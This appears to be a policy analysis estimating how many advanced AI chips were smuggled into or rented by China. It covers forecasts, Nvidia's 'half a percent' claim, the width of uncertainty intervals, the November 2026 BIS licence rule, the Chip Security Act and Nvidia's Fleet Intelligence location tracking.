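ChinaTalk revised its model in November 2026 and cut the rented share of China's supply from more than a third to about a fifth. The new model counts 1.2 million H100e of rented chips as suitable for advanced training. If that is close to everything China rents, a one-fifth share implies a total supply of about 6 million H100e, more than twice the April figure, so the lower share doesn't mean that Chinese companies were renting less.

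The new figures also cast some doubt on ChinaTalk's April estimate. Using Epoch AI's data, ChinaTalk counted about 700,000 H100e added between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor and nearby Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese. Subtracting that from the November figure of 1.2 million leaves about 500,000 at the start of the year, half of what ChinaTalk had estimated in April. Either the April estimate was too high, or the November figure leaves out many rented chips in small clusters.

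ChinaTalk also changed its position on whether Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training. In April, it said they probably couldn't because of the delay in sending data over such a long distance, which a reader disputed in the comments. By November, it was counting rented clusters towards large-scale training. Distance is a manageable problem. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with training data on hard drives in their suitcases, to use about 300 rented servers.

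The revision affects smuggling's share mainly by changing the total used to calculate it. If rented chips are a third of the compute suitable for advanced training, that compute totals about 3.6 million H100e. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would be 18% of this total if every smuggled chip were in a large cluster, and less if many are in small ones. Chips smuggled during 2026 would raise the share again.

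Renting may not remain the largest foreign source. The US rule of November 2026 requires licences for most renting, and ChinaTalk reports that Oracle cancelled a planned lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent that month. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, but the Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them. Approving them would have roughly doubled the rented pool.

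### Forecasts for 2026

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. At about 2.5 H100e each, that is 800,000 H100e. He expected legal H200s to make up about 60% and Huawei chips made in China about 25%. The remaining 15%, or 120,000 H100e, covered smuggled chips and Huawei chips made illegally abroad through proxies. He left out rented chips.

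On that forecast, smuggling in 2026 would be at most 120,000 H100e, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 for 2025. Part of the difference may come from disagreement about how much smuggling was already happening, since 120,000 is close to the CNAS estimate for 2024. But plentiful legal H200s would also have given buyers less reason to pay smugglers.

Grunewald's 60% corresponds to about 480,000 legal H200s, but at most about 120,000 of them had entered the mainland by November. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, China has in effect blocked the imports to encourage companies to buy domestic chips. That could have pushed more buyers towards smugglers or renting.

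Some Chinese companies found another legal substitute. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the export limits and used them for AI. ChinaTalk's April table has no line for these cards. The 80,000 Hours article also says that Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia began requiring export permits. This is some evidence that smuggling slowed, although the imports may have included legal servers and smugglers may have switched to other countries.

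The Institute for Progress has published figures for 2026 both with and without an estimate of smuggling. Its *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) gives the United States 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China if America exports no AI chips to China and nobody smuggles any. An earlier report gave a 31-fold advantage under the same conditions. The Institute assumes no smuggling to make the scenarios easy to compare, not as a prediction.

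The assumption greatly affects the result. In *AI American Dream*, Feith cites the Institute's estimate that in 2026 the United States would produce about 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. At that level of American output, a 31-fold US advantage implies about 220,000 for China. Smuggling at Epoch AI's 2025 rate would add roughly 190,000 and cut the advantage to about 17-fold.

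The Institute for Progress estimates that unrestricted H200 exports would shrink the American advantage from 21–49 times to 1.2–6.7 times. Its scenarios with legal H200 exports also include some smuggled Blackwells, so part of that fall comes from adding smuggled chips rather than from the H200s.

ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that in October 2026 the Institute later estimated China's actual compute stock at 4.6 million H100e, counting legal, domestic, smuggled and rented chips. About 1 million of that was rented. Hindustan Times reports that the Institute put the smuggled share at a fifth. If both figures describe the same total, smuggled chips come to about 920,000 H100e.

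That is about 260,000 more than Epoch AI's median for the end of 2025. If the Institute started from a similar figure, the difference would imply that smuggling continued in 2026 at a bit over half the previous year's pace. This is more than twice what Grunewald's forecast allows, and it is within the wide range of chip counts that SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts could represent.

The Institute's total is hard to reconcile with some of the others. Excluding rented chips, it puts 3.6 million H100e inside China, while the official Chinese figure for July corresponds to about 2.5 million and ChinaTalk's November shares imply nearly 5 million. A smuggled share of "a fifth" could therefore mean anything from about 500,000 to nearly a million H100e, depending on the total used.

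The Institute also expected China's compute to reach 8.8 million H100e in 2027, with the rented part growing to 2.8 million by the end of that year, according to ServerNews. The forecast came out a few weeks before the new American rule on rentals, so its figure for rented compute now looks too high unless the Commerce Department grants many licences.

### Nvidia's half of one percent

In an October 2026 statement to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia called diversion "insignificant" and "a drop in the bucket", citing a figure of under half a percent from recent court cases. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's computing power and a third of China's. These figures can all be right because they compare different things.

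Nvidia's statement doesn't include the calculation behind its share, but the chips in the Supermicro case, by far the largest to reach a court, would make up about that share if 20 million Nvidia chips are in service.

| Chips counted | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 in the Supermicro case | 20 million Nvidia chips in service | 0.4% |
| 466,000 smuggled (Epoch AI's median) | 20 million Nvidia chips in service | 2.3% |
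| 660,000 H100e (the same chips) | 22 million H100e worldwide | 3% |
| 660,000 H100e | 2.02 million H100e inside China | 33% |

The second row uses different evidence from the first, because Epoch AI also counts cases without charges, such as Megaspeed, and adds an estimate of undetected smuggling. The last row differs from the third only in its denominator, which makes the share eleven times as large.

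Half a percent is a sensible figure to use when asking how much of Nvidia's output is smuggled, but it is a very poor measure of how much smuggling helps China, which starts from a far smaller stock. A few percent of the world's compute is also a lot for a single user. Epoch AI notes that 660,000 H100e was about what xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the end of 2025.

The weakest part of Nvidia's statement is its comparison with "the ocean of domestic compute China already has". ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese-made chips total 904,000 H100e. If Nvidia meant those chips, the ones in the Supermicro case alone would equal 16% of that total, assuming they all reached China. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips would equal 73%.

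In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that people had smuggled computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted its technology and had complied with US export law, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. He also said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating.

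The acknowledgement shouldn't change any of the estimates, since they all already assumed that smuggling takes place. His account of the inspections is more useful. He told the senators that Megaspeed had blocked some of them, and that Nvidia "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". This fits the explanation that some missing chips were in unopened boxes, but it also weakens Nvidia's earlier assurances about where the hardware was.

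Huang blamed the smuggling on a supply chain too complicated to track, and said it happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". The Korea Times reports that Nvidia's servers often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months after delivery. If Nvidia can't track its chips that far, it can't rule out a total several times larger than the one in the court cases.

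## Why smuggled chips are the hardest part to bound

Every part of China's compute total is uncertain, and whether smuggled chips are the most uncertain part depends on the measure we use. The table compares the 90% intervals in ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate.

| Source | 90% interval (H100e) | Width | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395,000–570,000 | 175,000 | 1.4 |
| Domestic production | 560,000–1.1 million | 540,000 | 2.0 |
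| Remote access | 600,000–1.8 million | 1.2 million | 3.0 |
| Smuggled chips | 194,000–1.345 million | 1.15 million | 7.0 |

Smuggled chips are easily the most uncertain part of the total when measured by the ratio of the high estimate to the low one, which is the better measure of how little anyone knows about a quantity. Remote access is slightly more uncertain when measured by the gap between the two estimates, which better shows how much the uncertainty affects the total. ChinaTalk calls remote access the greatest uncertainty of all. If the total covers only chips inside China, smuggling is the most uncertain part on both measures.

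The factor of seven falls to about 4.4 if the errors for 2024 and 2025 are independent. Most of that spread comes from the CNAS estimate for 2024, whose upper end is about 45 times its lower end. ChinaTalk's own interval for 2025 spans a factor of only 3.2, barely more than the interval for remote access. Epoch AI's interval for 2025 spans a factor of nearly seven, which seems more realistic given how few sellers anyone counted that year.

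Remote access would also be easier to measure, because data centre operators know who their customers are. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say. A law could require them to disclose that share, but there is no company to ask about smuggled chips.

### Nobody has the full count

Legal imports appear in the accounts of a few public companies. Domestic production is harder to measure, but the range of estimates may narrow because, according to ChinaTalk, several Chinese chipmakers plan to sell shares and would have to publish prospectuses.

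Brokers and data-centre owners each know only about the smuggled servers they sold or installed, which are a small part of the total stock. If one smuggler confessed to everything, investigators would have the details of one case but would learn little about other smuggling rings. The Chinese government could probably assemble the best count, but it has published no breakdown that includes one.

Nvidia has the best records at the start of the supply chain, but it's unclear who at the company was responsible for checking where the chips went. According to The Korea Times, lawmakers said in December 2026 that Jensen Huang had described Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, as responsible for export-control compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it.

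### The errors don't cancel out

ChinaTalk's range for legal imports is wide mainly because it's hard to say what share of the A100s Nvidia sold worldwide went to China. Nobody was trying to mislead analysts about those sales, so a guess could be wrong in either direction.

False shipping records nearly all place chips outside China, so counts based on them tend to be too low, and collecting more records doesn't correct the error. An analyst learns no more from a hundred export declarations that name Kuala Lumpur than from ten if the same people wrote them all. Dealers inside China have an incentive to overstate their stock, because a large stock makes a seller look more reliable, so counts based on their claims tend to be too high. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

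### Cases depend on enforcement

The known cases also depend on where governments looked and how hard. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, told ChinaTalk in November 2026 that the Trump administration "simply hadn't been enforcing" the existing rules against smuggling. He is a former official judging his successors, and federal prosecutors did bring several large cases in 2025 and 2026. But if he is even partly right, a period with few known cases is weak evidence that little smuggling took place.

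The same problem will affect cases from 2027, after the Megaspeed affair made smuggling a major political issue. If smuggling fell by half while investigators became three times as likely to find it, the number of exposed chips would rise by 50%, and a reader of the news would conclude that the trade was growing.

Investigators have good reason to concentrate on Southeast Asia. McGuire says that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia all ranked among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. However, Chinese companies also rent a lot of computing power in the region, so we would expect high imports with or without smuggling. A smuggling ring that uses a country with few imports and no interested prosecutor may never appear on a case list.

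### How one case moved the median

Before the Supermicro indictment, ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025. ChinaTalk then raised its lower bound on smuggling, which increased the median by 30% to 312,000, even though the number of chips in China had not changed.

The median rose because the simulation could no longer produce totals as low as before. ChinaTalk's final interval, 176,000 to 565,000, is roughly what a lognormal distribution with the new median would give. If the upper end didn't change, the earlier interval, with a median of 240,000, would have started at about 100,000 (the square root of 100,000 × 565,000 is about 240,000).

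On that reading, the indictment raised the estimate and also made it look more certain, because the ratio of its upper end to its lower end fell from more than 5 to 3.2. It is odd for the range to narrow after a surprise. An analyst who learns of an alleged $2.5 billion scheme has good reason to raise the upper end too, because other schemes of that size may exist.

The increase of 72,000 H100e is about half of what Epoch AI assigns to the whole Supermicro case before discounts. Some of the servers would have arrived in 2024, and the old median may already have accounted for part of the rest.

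Estimates of smuggled chips can jump because known smuggling is concentrated in a few schemes that outsiders could easily have missed. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 89% of the H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's case list, and an outsider in early 2024 would have had little reason to include either of them. China's domestic chip production is also concentrated, but Huawei makes more than three quarters of it by computing power, and no analyst could overlook a company that prominent.

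News about smuggling also tends to push estimates up, because prosecutors can reveal a large scheme in a day, but no one announces that a suspected scheme never existed. A large downward revision would most likely come from missing hardware being found, such as the servers Megaspeed may have left in boxes.

### How many chips have demonstrably arrived?

A firm lower bound on smuggled chips requires evidence that particular chips reached China. American prosecutors don't usually need to provide it, because a smuggling charge can cover an attempted export. Seized chips can't be counted either, because they did not arrive. The table lists the cases with the most direct evidence of arrival, assuming eight chips per server where the sources count servers.

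| Evidence | Chips in China | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai loan filings | about 1,900 | Some of the older chips may have been legal imports |
| Operation Gatekeeper | 1,776 | An estimate from the plea deal |
| Taiwanese B300 case | 592 | Most defendants have not confessed |
| Florida case | 400 | The quantity comes from prosecutors |
| Qingyang loan documents | 256 | May be some of the Taiwanese servers |
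| Public tenders | 56 | May include old legal stock |
| **Total** | **about 5,000** | |

That is about 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips for 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case say $510 million of servers reached China. Adding those servers, at Epoch AI's price of $31,000 per chip, raises the floor to about 21,000 chips. Adding the $1 billion of chips reported by the Financial Times would raise it to about 45,000, but some of those chips may already be counted.

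Epoch AI's 90% interval starts at 211,000 chips, about ten times the floor that includes the Supermicro allegation. A higher figure is sensible because investigators can't have found everything, but it depends on assumptions about undetected smuggling, so it isn't a proven minimum. Someone who rejected those assumptions could defend a much lower number.

### Why the ceilings are loose

World production sets an upper limit on the number of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's world total is about 22 million H100e, and roughly a quarter of that, or 5.5 million, belongs to the unnamed owners in its "Other" category. If all the smuggled chips came from there, as Epoch AI assumes, they can't exceed 5.5 million, which is more than three times the top of Epoch AI's interval. To lower the limit, analysts would have to identify the legitimate owners one by one.

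Buyers' budgets don't provide a tighter limit. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s while Nvidia could sell them. The same amount would buy about 430,000 B200s at $42,000 each, or nearly 1.1 million H100e. That is about two thirds of Epoch AI's high estimate of 1.6 million H100e. Higher gray-market prices would reduce the number of chips this money could buy, but many of the buyers are private companies that don't publish their budgets.

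Electricity is even less useful as a national limit. Running 1.6 million H100e would take about 1.3 gigawatts if the chips were all B200s, or 2.4 gigawatts if they were all H100s, before cooling. China has thousands of gigawatts of generating capacity, so power rules out almost no estimate of the national total. It is a good check on whether a single building could hold the servers claimed to be in it.

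The tightest limit comes from China's official total for installed servers, which was equal to about 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025 if it is a 16-bit figure. On that reading, at most 650,000 of them could have been smuggled, which would rule out the upper half of Epoch AI's interval.

Nobody outside the government knows how complete the official figure is. If it covers only 70% of the country's AI chips, the true stock is about 2.3 million and the upper limit on smuggled chips doubles to 1.3 million. Servers still in their boxes would raise that limit further.

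### Chips without a manufacturer's support

Even a good count of smuggled chips would not show how much useful work they do. ChinaTalk says it's unclear how well other engineers could repair hardware that Nvidia won't service.

Repairs matter most in large training runs, where thousands of chips work on the same calculation and a few failures can interrupt all of them. The owner of smuggled servers may have to keep spares or strip parts from other machines. If one chip in ten were a spare, 660,000 H100e would do the work of about 594,000. That reduction is small compared with the uncertainty in the count, and it should be even smaller for companies that use the chips in separate servers to answer users' questions.

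### The November 2026 licence rule

The US government has started to require better records of chips going to the countries that smugglers have used most. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November.

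Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States don't need the licence if the exporter reports the shipments every month. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what each report must contain:

- the companies involved and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional users
- the product's name and export classification
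- the quantity, the date and the product's total processing performance

Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so dividing a shipment's total by 15,800 gives its size in H100e. The reports would therefore remove the guesswork about chip models that explains part of the gap between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates.

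These records will be most complete for the least suspicious buyers. Large American cloud companies will account for many of the monthly reports, and Epoch AI already assumes that smuggled chips don't come from them. The reports could at least be used to test that assumption. For other buyers, BIS will have licence applications, which it reviews case by case. According to ChinaTalk, BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year under the new rule. With that number, officials could in principle visit many of the sites.

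Both kinds of record can still be false, because the exporter relies partly on what the buyer tells it. In Operation Gatekeeper, the buyer was an American company, and Lenovo recorded an ordinary domestic sale. A report about a front company with an American parent could look much like a report about a real cloud provider. An official approval might even make analysts trust a false destination more, as with the failed inspections of Supermicro's customer.

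McGuire expects some smugglers to move to other countries, such as Bhutan or Nepal, and wants the US government to know about any purchase worth hundreds of millions of dollars, wherever the buyer is. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list, and a surge of servers into Bhutan would be much easier to notice than another large order in Malaysia.

The rule also formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide but was never enforced. The law firm A&O Shearman writes in its summary, *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), that the remaining licence requirement covers certain groups of countries, including China, as well as the five new ones. It adds that shipments already on their way when BIS published the rule can proceed under the old terms if they arrive within 30 days, so the new records will be incomplete until at least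 mid-December.

*NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. If dealers' prices in China rose sharply afterwards, that would suggest those countries had been an important source of smuggled chips. But Nvidia stopped its licensed H200 sales to China at around the same time, which could also raise prices.

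None of this creates records for servers that left Malaysia in 2024 or 2025. BIS could use the new applications to ask buyers about earlier purchases, but a company that sent its servers to China has little reason to apply. Outside researchers may not see the new data unless BIS or Congress publishes it, as a House committee did with the H200 licences.

The rule will probably do more to narrow the range for remote access. Data centres abroad that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days to keep doing so, and exporters are expected to keep records of how data centres check their customers. If BIS enforces this, which ChinaTalk is not sure it will, the government should soon have a much better idea of how many chips China rents outside the United States. The number rented inside the United States would stay uncertain because the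 rule doesn't cover those rentals.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would go further by requiring a way to check where chips are after delivery. It was not law in early December 2026. However, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that, according to people familiar with the negotiations, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century.

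*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism doesn't have to be part of the chip. Commerce could choose among several kinds, which would produce very different records.

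Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three options for tracking chips: inspections, company statements, and signals sent by the chips. Company statements would add little to the declarations that smugglers already falsify. Inspections are better, but Rehman notes that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice, so owners may know the date in advance and have time to prepare.

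Signals from the chip could provide much stronger evidence. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

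A slow reply is less informative, because a poor connection can also cause a delay. The distance limit applies to whatever device sent the reply, so the check is only as reliable as the proof that the right chip sent it. The bill would require companies to tell BIS when a check fails or when there is evidence of tampering, after allowing reasonable time for repairs. Anyone counting smuggled chips would have to treat the reported chips as unexplained at first, since some would just be broken.

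In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. He has nothing in writing from them, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it.

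The most useful part of the March text for counting chips may be a provision for a government register showing where each exported chip is and who uses it. If the register were complete, an analyst could count the chips whose location was unknown instead of estimating them from arrests. Rehman objects that the register is optional. Its entries could also be wrong if Commerce relied only on company statements.

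If the bill became law in December 2026 and Commerce used the full year, another 480,000 H100e could reach China before the duty took effect at Epoch AI's 2025 rate, or 120,000 at the highest rate Grunewald's 2026 forecast allows. The duty in the March text applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it would not cover a server that is already in Shenzhen and stays there. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years from the date the bill becomes law.

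### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software

Nvidia has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that can report where some of its chips are. In 2025 Nvidia described it as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for monitoring power use, temperature and errors. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software mandatory for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, as Megaspeed does.

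The customer installs a small program on each server and enrols the machine. The program sends data to a service run by Nvidia. Nvidia says this service can show a customer's chips by data centre or region. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system estimates location from server data and communication delays. Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations in government audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

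TecnoAndroid also reports that the software can check cryptographically whether Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips are genuine, but can't do this for Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200. A false record of a Hopper chip would therefore be harder to detect. This is a serious gap, because Epoch AI estimates that only about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

The more common problem will probably be missing records. A server sends no data if it is still in its box, if it is broken, or if the customer never enrolled it. If a neocloud buys 10,000 chips and enrols 9,000, somebody still has to visit its warehouse to check on the other 1,000. Nvidia says it will continue such visits after delivery.

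Nvidia announced the requirement without giving a start date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company had not disclosed any penalties or enforcement procedures either. The requirement doesn't cover American companies or foreign buyers that aren't neoclouds, so it would not have applied to Hao Global.

Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. So far the software monitors just over 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the total if 20 million are in service.

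Someone running smuggled servers in China has no reason to enrol them, so the software can only help limit the estimate by locating chips elsewhere. If Nvidia required neoclouds to enrol the hardware they already own, each chip located outside China would be one fewer that could have been smuggled. Suppose enrolment and other records located 4 million of the 5.5 million H100e in Epoch AI's "Other" category outside China. At most 1.5 million could then be smuggled, just below the top of Epoch AI's interval. Locating another million would lower the limit to 500,000, below Epoch AI's median. But even if every chip enrolled today were a B200 belonging to an owner in the "Other" category, the software would have located only about 250,000 H100e.
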